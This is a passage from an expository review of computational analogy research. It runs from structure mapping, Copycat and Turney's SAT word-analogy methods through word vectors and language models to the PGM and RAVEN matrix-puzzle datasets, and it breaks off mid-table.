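People did the part of the work that is harder for a computer. Carpenter and colleagues had a separate group of volunteers describe each cell on its own, and they coded the most common wording, such as "diamond" and "vertical dark line". The programs also started with a list of rule types and had only to recognise which ones applied. The researchers argued that every student could describe the common rules on at least some problems, so knowing them did not separate good solvers from average ones. That is a fair defence of a theory about differences between students, but the programs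 don't test whether a machine can find rules by itself.

### Structure mapping

The American psychologist Dedre Gentner asked more generally what people carry over from one thing to another when they draw an analogy. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) begins with "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4". The analogy "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400" is just as good, although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200, because only the relation "twice as great" counts.

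Gentner's theory separates attributes, which describe one object ("the sun is yellow"), from relations, which link two or more ("the planet revolves around the sun"). In an analogy, people discard attributes and try to keep relations. When they can't keep every relation, they prefer those that belong to a connected system, which she calls systematicity. Her main example compares a hydrogen atom to the solar system.

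| Solar system | Atom | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The sun is yellow | Dropped | It describes one object |
| The sun is hotter than the planet | Dropped | It is a relation, but unconnected to the others |
| The sun is more massive than the planet | The nucleus is more massive than the electron | It helps to determine which body circles which |
| The planet revolves around the sun | The electron revolves around the nucleus | It follows from the attraction and the masses |

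These rules depend on the form of the statements, not their subject. "The glove covers the hand" and "the second cell has one more square than the first" are both relations between two things, so the theory handles them the same way. On this view, once someone has described pictures or words as relations, a single process can compare them, which would be a reason for the two tests to go together.

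Gentner's group turned the theory into a program, the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME). Forbus, Gentner and colleagues explain how it works in *Analogy just looks like high level perception* (1998). SME takes two lists of statements and pairs up those that could match. Relations can normally match only if they have the same label. SME throws out combinations in which one object corresponds to two, or in which two relations match but the objects they link do not. It combines the remaining pairs into a few interpretations and favours those with the most connected structure. If the first list contains a statement that is connected to the matched ones but missing from the second list, SME adds a counterpart to the second as a guess.

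Such guesses can be useful. PHINEAS, a program that includes SME, received a description of a hot brick cooling in cold water but contained no concept of heat flow to explain it. It found a stored example in which liquid flows until two pressures are equal, and proposed that a similar process equalizes temperatures.

Because the labels must match, the result depends heavily on the wording. If one list has "covers" for the glove and the other has "is worn on" for the sock, the basic matching step finds no shared relation, even though the analogy is just as good. SME can sometimes rewrite statements to improve the match, but someone or something still has to provide the original statements.

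### Copycat and the letter strings

Hofstadter and his doctoral student Melanie Mitchell wanted a program that would build its own descriptions. Because real situations were far too complex for the computers of the 1980s, they limited the program to the alphabet. Their program, Copycat, solves letter-string analogies, such as "if abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?" The usual answer is ijl, because the last letter is replaced by the next letter of the alphabet.

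If the new string is iijjkk, changing just the last letter gives iijjkl, but most people prefer to treat the string as three pairs and answer iijjll. The idea of a pair doesn't help with abc and becomes relevant only when the solver sees the second string. With xyz the usual rule fails, since no letter follows z. One neat solution is to reverse everything and move the first letter back one step, which gives wyz.

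In *The Right Concept at the Right Time*, Mitchell and Hofstadter ask how an idea that seemed irrelevant at first becomes relevant while someone is trying to understand a situation. Their program, Copycat, models this process with three parts. A network holds concepts such as "successor" and "opposite", and activity in one spreads to its neighbours. A workspace holds the groups and links the program has built so far in the strings. Many small pieces of code compete to run, with the choice among them partly random, and each may add a link, build a group or break one up.

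Copycat uses a number called the temperature to track how well its current structures fit together. While the temperature is high, the program readily tears down what it has built, and as it falls, the program settles on an answer. Different runs can therefore end with different answers. Copycat usually gives the obvious answer. It finds cleverer answers less often, though some of them end with a lower temperature.

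Much of Copycat was also written by hand. In *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, a review of the group's book of the same title, Burns (1995) notes as a possible criticism that the designer writes the small pieces of code in advance. Hofstadter and Mitchell gave Copycat the means to describe a string, and it produces the description itself, whereas the programs for Raven's test received the descriptions. But Copycat's means of description cover only letters, so it cannot attempt a matrix or a word analogy. About thirty years later, researchers gave similar letter strings to GPT-3.

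### Who writes the description?

In *High-level perception, representation, and analogy* (Chalmers, French and Hofstadter, 1992), Hofstadter's group objected to AI programs that start from hand-coded descriptions. They argued that any situation has far more features than a description can include, so describing it means choosing the ones that matter. Which ones matter depends on what the situation is being compared with, as with the pairs in iijjkk. They concluded that a person who writes the description with the analogy in mind has already seen the analogy, and the program only has to do the matching.

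In the glove example, a programmer who types "covers(glove, hand)" and "covers(sock, foot)" has found the narrow relation before the program starts.

Chalmers and colleagues went further, arguing that perception can't be separated from the rest of thought even in principle, so researchers shouldn't assume that a future "representation module" will supply the descriptions. *Vision and Description*, part of a 1971 progress report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had already used a figure puzzle like Evans's to argue that there is little point in treating perception as distinct from thought. Hofstadter's Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition avoids the phrase "analogical reasoning" and describes making analogies as a kind of seeing.

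Forbus and colleagues reject the charge that their descriptions give the answer away. They say that SME's input usually includes irrelevant and misleading statements, that some of it is far larger than anything Copycat handles, and that programs written for other purposes produced much of it. They also argue that describing and matching can influence each other and still be separate processes. PHINEAS alternates between the two, going back to fill in details after a first match, and researchers can still study each step by itself.

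The reply is more convincing against the claim that the two steps are inseparable than against the claim that description is the hard part. A list with irrelevant items added still contains the right relation under the right label, and choosing that relation from a list is easier than thinking of it. Descriptions written by another program answer the objection better, because nobody tailored them to the analogy. Researchers applying this approach to pictures eventually returned to Raven's test.

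CogSketch, a program from Forbus's group, takes drawings as input. It represents each drawn object as a symbol, adds the spatial relations among the objects, and passes the result to SME for comparison (Donvito and Lieto, *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, 2026). In 2017, Andrew Lovett and Forbus published a model that used CogSketch and SME to solve Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices.

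Lovett and Forbus's model compares the cells in a row and describes how the row changes. It then compares that description with the one for the next row, so the solution is an analogy between two sets of differences. If the model cannot align two figures, it describes them in another way, such as by breaking a shape into its edges, and compares them again. Lovett and Forbus reported that the model matched adult performance and that the problems that were hard for it were also hard for people.

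This result partly supports both sides. The model compares pictures with the same matching process that SME applies to stories and physics, as Gentner's theory predicts. But it needs to redescribe figures when a comparison fails, which is close to the earlier claim by Hofstadter's group that descriptions depend on the comparison. People also helped by drawing the figures as separate objects and choosing which spatial relations the program could compute.

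Word analogies require knowledge that a program can't get from the words' letters. ANALOGY could work out that one figure was inside another from the positions of their lines, by counting crossings, but the letters in "glove" and "hand" don't show that a glove covers a hand. The same matching process could serve both tests, but learning to describe drawings would not teach a program what gloves are for.

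## Word analogies solved from large collections of text, 2003 to 2021

Sentences about gloves and hands often show how the two are related, but early programs did not use such sentences. Argus, which attempted word analogies in 1965, relied on a small network of word meanings that its programmer had built by hand, and it could solve only the questions the programmer had anticipated. In the early 2000s, researchers began to take knowledge of how words are related from ordinary web pages instead.

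Turney and Littman (2003), in *Learning Analogies and Semantic Relations*, describe one such method and the 374 questions on which they tested it. The questions are of the kind used in the SAT. Turney and Littman took 190 from a book of real exams, 80 from guidebooks and 104 from websites. Each question gives a pair of words and five more pairs to choose from. In one of them, mason is to stone as:

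- teacher is to chalk
- carpenter is to wood
- soldier is to gun
- photograph is to camera
- book is to word

As with the mason and the wall, "works with" is too broad a relation, and only "makes things out of" singles out the carpenter.

The SAT dropped analogies in 2005. The College Board, which runs the exam, presented this as part of a shift to reflect changes in the curriculum, according to *Corpus-based Learning of Analogies and Semantic Relations*, the journal version of the 2003 report. Turney later wrote that the apparent reason was a belief that the questions discriminated against minorities. Researchers kept using the 374 questions to test machines.

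### Counting the phrases that join two words

Turney and Littman assumed that the phrases joining two words reflect the relation between them. They chose 64 joining terms, such as "of", "for" and "in the", and put each between the two words in both orders, which gave 128 phrases per pair. They then used the search engine AltaVista to count the web pages containing each phrase. For traffic and street, "traffic in the street" had 544 hits and "street on traffic" had 7. For water and riverbed, "water in the riverbed" had 77 and "riverbed on water" had none. The two pairs have similar patterns of hits, although water is not much like traffic.

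The program took the logarithm of each count, so that very common phrases did not dominate the rest, and compared the resulting lists of 128 numbers. In this invented example with three phrases, X is the first word of the pair and Y is the second.

| Pair | "X on the Y" | "Y in a X" | "X of the Y" |
|---|---|---|---|
| glove, hand | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| sock, foot | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| toe, foot | 1 | 0 | 3 |

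The program measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two lists. It multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the total by the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A cosine of 1 means the same mix of phrases, and 0 means no phrase in common. For glove and sock, the sum is 3×2 + 2×2 + 0×0 = 10 and the lengths are 3.61 and 2.83, so the cosine is 0.98. For glove and toe, it is 3 ÷ (3.61 × 3.16), or 0.26, so the program would pick the sock.

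On the SAT questions, this method got 176 of 374 right, or 47%, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In a harder test, Turney and Littman pooled the correct answers to 369 questions and had the program choose among all of them for each question. The official answer came first for 8.4% of the questions and in the top ten for 29.5%. Some of the "wrong" choices were good analogies. For tourniquet and bleeding, for example, the program ranked antidote and poisoning first, while the official answer, splint and movement, was not in the top ten.

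### Latent Relational Analysis

The method relied on 64 joining terms that people had picked by intuition, and many word pairs rarely occur together in a short phrase. Turney's *Similarity of Semantic Relations* (2006) addressed both weaknesses with a method called Latent Relational Analysis. Its worked example is the question "quart is to volume as mile is to distance".

1. **Find stand-ins.** The program looks up words similar to "quart" and to "volume" in an automatically built thesaurus and swaps them in, which gives 20 new pairs. It keeps the three that occur together most often in a collection of about 50 billion words from the web. For quart and volume, these were litre and volume, gallon and volume, and, by mistake, pumping and volume.
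2. **Collect phrases.** It finds every phrase of up to five words that begins with one word of a pair and ends with the other, such as "volume of milk in quarts".
3. **Turn phrases into patterns.** It replaces some, all or none of the words in the middle with blanks, so that one phrase can yield up to eight patterns. It keeps the 4,000 patterns that the most pairs share.
4. **Count.** It builds a table with a row for each pair and a column for each pattern, in both word orders. The table has 17,232 rows and 8,000 columns, and about 94% of the cells are zero. The program gives more weight to patterns that are common for some pairs and rare for others, because a pattern that is spread evenly says little about any one relation.
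5. **Compress.** A standard technique called singular value decomposition replaces the 8,000 columns with 300 new ones, each a blend of the old, chosen to reproduce the table as closely as possible. Patterns that tend to go with the same pairs end up blended together, so two pairs can look alike even if they share few exact phrases.
6. **Compare.** The program computes the cosine for the original pairs and for every combination of stand-ins. It then averages the cosines that are at least as high as the original one.

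The original cosine for quart and volume against mile and distance was 0.525. The best combination, gallon and volume against mile and length, reached 0.781. All four comparisons that used "pumping", a mistake from the first step, fell below 0.525, so the last step excluded them. The average of the remaining comparisons was 0.677, compared with 0.428 for the runner-up, friction and heat.

Latent Relational Analysis answered 210 of the 374 questions correctly, or 56%, and took nine days to run. The older method, with its fixed list of phrases, scored 38.5% using the same 50 billion words. Turney also switched off parts of the program to measure what each contributed. The score fell to 49.5% without the stand-ins and to 52.9% without the compression, though the second drop was small enough to be chance.

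Turney tested whether several simpler methods could reach such a score. One ignores relations and measures only how similar mason is to carpenter and stone is to wood. The best of six measures of word similarity scored 35% this way. This is better than guessing, because the corresponding words in some SAT analogies are similar, but far below 56%. Another method picks the option whose two words occur together most often. It scored 12%, worse than guessing, and Turney suspects that the test's designers chose distractors to defeat it.

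Turney also checked whether the program's numbers contain anything like a stated relation, for example whether the largest number in the row for ostrich and bird belongs to the pattern "is the largest". He found no such simple match. With only the strongest pattern in each row, the program answered 30.5% of the questions correctly, and it needed about 300 patterns to come close to its full score. So it can choose the right answer without producing a reason that a person would recognise.

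### Where the human score comes from

Turney describes his program's 56% as statistically equivalent to the human average of 57%, and later researchers have used the same benchmark. However, Turney and Littman calculated the human average from published SAT results, not by testing people on the 374 questions.

In 2002 the average SAT verbal score of college-bound high-school seniors was 504 on a scale from 200 to 800, or about 36 raw points on the 78 verbal questions. The test gave one point for a right answer, nothing for a skipped one, and took off a quarter of a point for a wrong one. If a student answers all 78 questions and gets *c* right, then *c* − (78 − *c*)/4 = 36, so *c* is about 44, or 57% of the questions.

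This calculation assumes that nobody skips a question. A student with 40 right, 16 wrong and 22 skipped also has 36 points, but only 51% right. It also assumes that analogies were as hard as the other verbal questions, though the book that supplied the real exams suggests they may have been slightly harder. The 184 questions from other sources also seem harder than the 190 real ones, since Latent Relational Analysis got 51% of the former right and 61% of the latter. These three points suggest that the average applicant would have scored somewhat below 57% on this set, so Turney's claim to have matched the average applicant seems fair, and perhaps a little understated. The average applicant is not a high standard, though, since a student in the top 2% got more than 90% of the verbal questions right.

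### King minus man plus woman

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and coworkers popularized a different approach. Their program, word2vec, learns a list of numbers for each word, called a word vector, by predicting which words appear near each other in text. Words that occur in similar surroundings get similar vectors. Surprisingly, simple arithmetic on the vectors could solve analogies. As *Words, Concepts, and the Geometry of Analogy* (2016) explains, the step from "man" to "woman" has roughly the same length and direction as the step from "king" to "queen", so the four words form a parallelogram. To solve "man is to woman as king is to what?", a program computes king − man + woman and finds the word whose vector is closest to the result.

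Real vectors usually have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the method and its main problem. Suppose that "man" is (2, 1), "woman" is (3, 1), "king" is (2, 8) and "queen" is (5, 8). Then king − man + woman is (3, 8). That point is two steps from "queen" but only one from "king", so the nearest word is "king", which was already in the question. Programs avoid this by excluding the three words in the question, which leaves "queen" as the nearest.

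Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, measured how much the method depends on that rule. He used Mikolov's test set of 19,544 questions in 14 categories, such as capitals and their countries, or singular nouns and their plurals. Without the rule, the method almost never worked. The nearest word was the third word of the question ("king" in the example) 93% of the time, and the second word another 5%. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) notes the same weakness, and *Sentence Analogies* (2020) describes the improvement from the rule as drastic.

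Excluding the words in the question is reasonable, since a person would do the same, but it makes a correct answer weak evidence that the arithmetic captured the relation. If a noun's nearest neighbour is usually its plural, a program that skips the arithmetic and returns the nearest neighbour will still get most plurals right. Linzen tested this by ignoring the first pair and found that the nearest neighbour alone was right for 70% of plurals. Taking the step in the opposite direction was still right 45% of the time.

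Over all the categories, the full method scored 60% with one set of vectors. The nearest neighbour alone scored about 24%, and using the second and third words without the first scored about 31%. The arithmetic therefore helps, but up to half of the score needs only part of the question. Reversing the questions also lowered accuracy. Matching common capitals to their countries fell from 90% to 53% when the program had to go from country to capital, even though the distance between the two is the same in both directions.

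*Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) demonstrates the problem with the question "man is to apple as woman is to what?", which the method answers with "apples". The step from "man" to "woman" has nothing to do with plurals, but it is small, and "apples" is close to "apple". When other singular nouns replaced "apple", the method returned the plural 76% of the time.

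*Analogies Explained* (2019) supports the arithmetic with a mathematical account of why it should work. Roughly, the equation holds when the words likely to appear around "king" and "woman" together are also those likely to appear around "man" and "queen" together. The error shrinks as this match improves and as the statistical ties within each pair weaken. On this account, the parallelogram is a real consequence of how people use words, and Linzen's results show that the standard test detects it poorly.

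### Language models take the SAT questions

In 2020 OpenAI tested its language model GPT-3 on the 374 questions. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives the example "audacious is to boldness as sanctimonious is to hypocrisy". GPT-3 answered 53.7% correctly with no worked examples, 59.1% with one and 65.2% with several. It had learned from a huge amount of general text and had no special method for analogies.

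GPT-3 might have seen some of the questions during training, since 104 of them came from websites. OpenAI had tried to remove test questions from the training text, but a bug left some in. It then rescored the model on questions that shared no run of 13 words with that text. On most tests the scores barely changed, and the SAT questions are not among those OpenAI singled out as suspicious. This check can find a copied question, but it would miss a sentence explaining that sanctimonious people are hypocrites, which would help the model just as much.

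A year later, *BERT is to NLP what AlexNet is to CV* (Ushio, Espinosa-Anke and colleagues, 2021) compared several smaller language models with the older methods. The researchers turned each option into a sentence, such as "word is to language as note is to music", and chose the option whose sentence the model gave the highest probability. The table lists their results with the earlier ones, all on the full set of 374 questions.

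| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20% |
| Similarity of single words (Turney) | 35% |
| Counts of 128 fixed phrases (Turney and Littman) | 47% |
| Word vectors, best of three kinds (Ushio and colleagues) | 50% |
| GPT-3, no examples | 54% |
| Latent Relational Analysis (Turney) | 56% |
| Average college applicant, estimated | 57% |
| GPT-2, with settings tuned on the same questions (Ushio and colleagues) | 58% |
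| GPT-3, several examples | 65% |

Ushio and colleagues regard the GPT-2 figure as an upper bound, because they picked the settings that worked best on the same questions they were scoring. With default settings, GPT-2 got 41%. So a program from the mid-2000s that counted phrases still scored higher than GPT-3 did without examples, and much higher than GPT-2 did with default settings.

The comparison also showed that Mikolov's questions are much easier than the SAT questions. Ushio and colleagues turned 500 of Mikolov's into multiple-choice questions with four options. FastText word vectors got 97% of these right, but only 48% of the SAT questions held back for testing. A high score on capitals and plurals is therefore weak evidence of how well a solver can work out an unfamiliar relation.

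### Larger models since 2021

GPT-3 had already scored above the estimated human average when given examples. The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) reports that GPT-4, released in 2023, matched or exceeded people on some sets of word analogies. It also describes RelBERT, a model released after GPT-3 and trained to give similar vectors to pairs of words with similar relations. RelBERT was given no example analogy questions, but it scored higher than GPT-3 did with examples.

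By 2026 researchers were asking whether models produce better analogies than people do. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, on 846 analogies that people had also completed. The analogies were not multiple-choice, so human judges rated the quality of the models' and people's answers. The researchers interpret the results as support for the parallelogram theory, the theory behind king − man + woman.

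In 2022, *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* tested GPT-3 on the 374 SAT questions again, along with three other sets of word analogies and a set of matrix puzzles in text form.

### Learned relations or stored associations

Researchers agree that these programs answer many questions correctly, but they disagree about whether the programs use the relation between two words or only the fact that some words go together.

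Turney argues that a program can learn relations from raw text. In *Analogy Perception Applied to Seven Tests of Word Comprehension* (2009), he presents a successor to his earlier program as an answer to the complaint by Hofstadter's group that AI researchers hand-write the descriptions their programs use. The new program finds patterns such as "X cut the Y" in text without being told that masons cut stone, and the same program handles analogies, synonyms and antonyms. Turney anticipates the objection that this is not perception in the sense Hofstadter's group meant. He replies that turning text into a representation of abstract relations is a form of perception, though a simple and restricted one that lacks the richness of human perception.

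His strongest evidence is the gap between 35% for word similarity and 56% for patterns, because the patterns describe pairs of words rather than single words. It is also hard to explain by association why the 2003 program matched "tourniquet" and "bleeding" with "antidote" and "poisoning", since neither "antidote" nor "poisoning" is especially close to "bleeding".

Critics reply that test questions can often be answered by word association. Ushio and colleagues hid one of the two words in every option, which should make it impossible to compare relations. The model RoBERTa still got 39% of the SAT questions right, against 53% with both words visible. The researchers conclude that the words in the correct option tend to be closer to the words in the question than the words in the wrong options are. Word association could therefore account for a good part of RoBERTa's score above the 20% expected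 from guessing.

A better test offers a wrong answer that is more closely associated with the given word than the right answer is. Petersen and van der Plas (2023), in *Can Language Models Learn Analogical Reasoning?*, used a set of such questions built by psychologists. In "tarantula is to spider as bee is to what?", the right answer is "insect", but the other option, "hive", is more closely associated with "bee". They trained the language model BERT on 4,930 true and false analogies, so that in a true analogy the vector from the first word to the second would point in the same direction as the vector from the third to the fourth. They report that the trained model came close to human scores on the psychologists' questions, which were not in its training data.

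Their other results give less reason to think the model had learned a general skill. On labeling analogies as true or false, where guessing gets 50%, training raised its accuracy from 52% to 72% overall but only from 52% to 59% on the SAT questions. Most of the training material came from a set of scientific and metaphorical analogies that reuse the same words in many combinations, so the words in a test item may have appeared in the training material, though the item itself did not. On picking the true analogy from two, FastText vectors with no such training got 81%, compared with 84% for the trained model.

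Petersen and van der Plas also cite work by Czinczoll and colleagues, who trained models on analogies about capitals, word forms and categories. The training made the models worse at scientific and metaphorical analogies. If the models had learned a general way of comparing relations, the training should have improved their performance on these analogies, or at least not hurt it.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The results from Turney onwards are good evidence that programs can extract information about relations from text. They are weaker evidence of reasoning, because a program that has stored "a bee is an insect" and "a tarantula is a spider" has most of the answer before it reads the question. People rely on stored knowledge too, which is why psychologists count vocabulary as part of what a word analogy measures. A matrix puzzle can't be solved this way, because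 its rule, such as the number of shapes rising by one along a row, has to be worked out from the grid.

Some researchers have therefore looked for text problems whose relations are not already stored. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026) tests five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro, on letter sequences that depart from the normal alphabet. It argues that any large enough set of internet training data includes many worked analogies similar to those in a test, which makes it difficult to tell reasoning about structure from memorised patterns.

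## Generated matrix datasets for neural networks, 2015 to 2019

A solver can't answer a matrix puzzle from stored knowledge, but a neural network still has to learn from examples how to solve one. A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights and adds up the results. Stabinger, Peer and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts*, describe the usual training procedure. For each example, a program compares the network's output with the correct answer, calculates how a small change in each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. Unlike FAIRAVEN, which Carpenter and colleagues supplied with a list of rules, the network receives none. If its answers come to fit a rule, such as the number of shapes rising along a row, that is because fitting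 the rule reduced its errors.

Raven's advanced test has only 48 problems, and a network with a million weights could get all of them right by memorising the answers. Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2022), in *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, a survey of such networks, note that Raven's hand-made puzzles may be too few even for simple statistical methods. Networks may need a great many more. PGM, a dataset from 2018, has 1.2 million training puzzles. A later network called STSN got 98% of new PGM puzzles right after training on all 1.2 million. In *Slot Abstractors* (2024), it got 53% after training on a fifth of them, or 240,000 puzzles.

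### A program that writes puzzles

Psychologists had already begun to generate matrices by computer for testing people. In 2010 Matzen and coworkers published the Sandia matrix generator, which recombined rules they had extracted by hand from Raven's standard test. In 2015 Wang and Su described a more general method in *Automatic Generation of Raven's Progressive Matrices*. They wanted new problems for practice and examinations.

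Wang and Su wrote each rule as a logical statement that, for a given attribute, the values in the three cells of every row satisfy the same condition. They generalised Carpenter's rule types into three forms.

- **One cell determines the next.** The number of shapes might rise by one at each step.
- **Two cells determine the third.** Suppose the first cell has dots at the top and left, and the second has dots at the left and right. Under OR, the third cell has every dot that appears in either (top, left and right). Under AND, it has only the dot they share (left). Under XOR, it has the dots that appear in just one of them (top and right).
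- **Three cells form a fixed set.** Every row might contain a circle, a square and a triangle in any order.

To make a puzzle, the program picks one or more attributes, chooses a type of rule for each and fills in values at random. It can also add irrelevant variation, such as random shading, as long as this doesn't create another rule.

Wang and Su required that exactly one answer option satisfy every rule, and that a solver who misses any rule be left with at least two options. In the earlier puzzle whose answer is three squares, one distractor has two squares and another has three circles, which meets this requirement. The program makes each wrong option the same way, by breaking one rule and keeping the others.

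The program took less than four milliseconds per puzzle on a desktop computer, so it could produce 1.2 million puzzles in under 80 minutes.

Wang and Su also checked whether their puzzles resembled real ones by giving 24 volunteers from their university 30 problems from Raven's advanced test and 30 generated problems with similar numbers and types of rules. Error rates on the two sets were close enough to pass a statistical test of equivalence. But the test was lenient for the hardest problems, because it allowed a gap of up to 24 percentage points on those with three rules, compared with 9 points on those with one. Similar error rates also do not show that the two sets measure the same ability. That would require evidence that the same people do well on both sets, from a sample much larger than 24.

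### How PGM builds a puzzle

In 2017 Hoshen and Werman trained a network on Raven-style pictures, but it only had to complete single rows or columns. Barrett, Hill and colleagues at DeepMind moved on to full matrices in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (2018). They drew on Carpenter's rule types and Wang and Su's generator to create the Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM) dataset.

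The plan for each puzzle is a set of one to four triples, each containing a relation, an object and an attribute. The relation is a progression, OR, AND, XOR or "consistent union", meaning a fixed set of three values. The object is either the shapes in a panel or the lines drawn behind them. The attribute is size, type, colour, position or number. Only 29 of the 50 possible combinations are usable. For example, lines vary only in colour and type, and a progression of line types makes no sense.

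The program then makes a puzzle in four steps:

1. **Choose the triples.** It might pick (progression, shape, number) and (XOR, line, type).
2. **Choose values that obey them.** The number of shapes might run 1, 2, 3 in the first row and 2, 4, 6 in the second, while the lines in the third cell are those that appear in just one of the first two cells.
3. **Choose values for everything else.** The remaining attributes, such as the shapes' colour, either stay the same throughout the grid or vary at random as a distraction. The program checks that the random values don't form a rule by accident.
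4. **Draw the panels.** The network receives only the pixels of the eight given panels and eight options.

Because the program keeps the triples, researchers know which rules a network was trained on and can hold back particular rules or values for the test.

### The Wild Relation Network

Barrett and colleagues first tried standard networks for recognising images. These did poorly, so they designed the Wild Relation Network, or WReN, whose name honours Mary Wild, who helped her husband John Raven develop his test. It scores one option at a time:

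1. A small image network turns each of the eight given panels, and the option, into a list of numbers tagged with the panel's position.
2. A second network, *g*, takes two of these lists at a time and produces a new list, which can record how the two panels are related.
3. The program adds up the new lists for all the pairs.
4. A third network, *f*, turns the total into a single score.

The score of option *k* is *f*(Σ *g*(*y*, *z*)), where *y* and *z* each range over the eight given panels and option *k*. The sum has 81 terms because it includes each pair of the nine panels in both orders and each panel paired with itself. The program scores all eight options with the same weights and picks the one with the highest score.

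WReN solved 62.6% of new puzzles of the same kinds as those in training, where guessing would solve 12.5%. The best standard image network, ResNet-50, solved 42.0%. Part of the difference came from scoring the options separately, since a version of ResNet that did so solved 48.0%. Barrett and colleagues credit much of the rest to WReN's comparison of pairs of panels.

On puzzles with a single rule, WReN got 80% right when the rule governed the number of shapes and 26% when it governed their size. The logic of the rules is the same, so the gap suggests that the network had trouble detecting small differences in size. Among the five relations, it did worst on XOR, at 53%. Any two cells are compatible with XOR until the third is known, so WReN has to reconstruct the rule from a sum over pairs of cells. Later networks examined whole rows and columns, and one of them, MRNet, got 93.4% on the same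 kind of test.

Barrett and colleagues also trained a ResNet on the eight answer options without the grid. Its accuracy was 22.4%, well above the 12.5% expected from guessing, so the options alone gave modest clues to the answer.

### Eight ways to split the puzzles

PGM comes in eight versions, or splits, each with 1.2 million training puzzles, 20,000 for checking progress during training and 200,000 for testing. In the neutral split, the test puzzles are new but use the same triples and values as the training puzzles. The other seven are out-of-distribution tests, where every test puzzle contains something that the training puzzles lacked.

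In the table of WReN's scores, the "familiar" column shows accuracy on new puzzles of the same kinds as those in training, and the next column shows accuracy on the test. Barrett and colleagues warn against comparing test scores across splits, because some sets of puzzles are harder than others, so the fair comparison is along each row. For the last column, they also trained the network to name the relations, objects and attributes in each puzzle.

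| Split | What is new in the test | Familiar | Test | Test, after learning to name the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing but the individual puzzles | 63.0% | 62.6% | 76.9% |
| Interpolation | Colours and sizes that fall between those seen in training | 79.0% | 64.4% | 67.4% |
| Held-out pairs of triples | Two known triples that never occurred together | 63.9% | 41.9% | 56.3% |
| Held-out attribute pairs | Rules on two attributes that never had rules together | 46.7% | 27.2% | 51.7% |
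| Held-out triples | Seven of the 29 triples | 63.4% | 19.0% | 20.1% |
| Held-out line type | Any rule on the type of line | 59.5% | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Held-out shape colour | Any rule on the colour of shapes | 59.1% | 12.5% | 13.0% |
| Extrapolation | Colours and sizes beyond the range seen in training | 69.3% | 17.2% | 15.5% |

WReN did fairly well on new combinations of familiar rules, especially after it had been trained to name the rules. It mostly failed when a rule applied to a new feature. After training on XOR with line colours and on many other rules, it did no better than guessing when a rule governed the colour of shapes. Barrett and colleagues point out that a person who has mastered XOR for line colours could almost certainly apply it to shape colours too.

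The extrapolation split uses the same rules as the interpolation split, so the network may instead have failed to perceive shades and sizes outside its training data, rather than failed to reason about them. The scores alone don't show which failure occurred.

After seven more years of work, solvers could answer nearly all the neutral puzzles, but these gaps remained. The solver in *Johnny* (2025) got 99.0% on neutral puzzles and 87.3% on interpolation, but 18.8% on extrapolation and 13.3% when shape colour was held out. Also training it on the rule labels raised its scores on both kinds of held-out pairs to 98.0%, but its extrapolation score fell to 13.0%. The network in *Slot Abstractors*, which separates each panel into objects before comparing them, got 39.3% on extrapolation, the highest of the eleven networks the researchers compared, but only 14.3% on held-out shape colour.

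### RAVEN's layouts and rules

In *RAVEN*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2019) thought that PGM had too many puzzles and too little variety. Their dataset, named in honour of John Raven, has 70,000 puzzles divided equally among seven layouts. Of these, 42,000 are for training and 14,000 each for validation and testing. In 2026, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* used 20 puzzles from each layout to test language models.

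RAVEN's program describes every panel as a tree with five levels: scene, structure, component, layout and entity. For example, a panel might show a large circle with four small squares inside it. The scene has an "inside and outside" structure with two components, the outer figure and the inner group. The outer component's layout is a single central place, and the inner component's layout is a two-by-two grid. The entities are the circle and the squares. Number and position are attributes of the layout, while type (the shape), size and colour are attributes of the entities. The program picks a tree, applies the rules to it and draws the result, so every picture comes with a full written description.

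Each attribute in a component follows one of four rules along the row:

- **Constant:** the value stays the same.
- **Progression:** the value rises or falls by one or two at each step.
- **Arithmetic:** the third value is the sum or difference of the other two.
- **Distribute three:** the row contains the same three values as the other rows, in any order.

RAVEN uses Carpenter's rule types, except that Zhang and colleagues merged the two-value rule into the three-value rule by treating an empty place as a value. Unlike PGM, RAVEN applies its rules only along rows. The rotation of the figures and whether all the figures in a group look alike vary freely as noise.

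Zhang and colleagues emphasise that their RAVEN puzzles have 6.29 rules on average, compared with 1.37 in PGM. The comparison exaggerates the difference in difficulty. RAVEN's 440,000 rules over 70,000 puzzles come to exactly four per component, as four of its layouts have two components and three have one. Many of these rules hold a value constant, which PGM doesn't count as a rule. Carpenter and colleagues had found that constant rules add almost no difficulty for people.

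The program made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the correct answer. This method followed Wang and Su's principle, but other researchers soon found that it left a large shortcut in the answer sets.

### People and networks on RAVEN

Barrett and colleagues gave no human baseline for PGM, and Zhang and colleagues made a point of providing one. They recruited college students, let them practise on puzzles with only one non-constant rule, and then tested them on harder puzzles from all seven layouts. The students got 84.41% right. Zhang and colleagues did not state how many students took part, but each layout's score matches a fraction of 44 (for example, 95.45% is 42 out of 44). That would fit a small group, so differences of a few points between layouts mean little.

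The table compares the students with WReN and the best network Zhang and colleagues tried, a ResNet with an added module whose computations follow the panel's tree structure.

| Layout | What a panel contains | Students | WReN | ResNet with tree module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center | One figure | 95% | 13% | 58% |
| 2×2 grid | Up to four figures | 82% | 29% | 47% |
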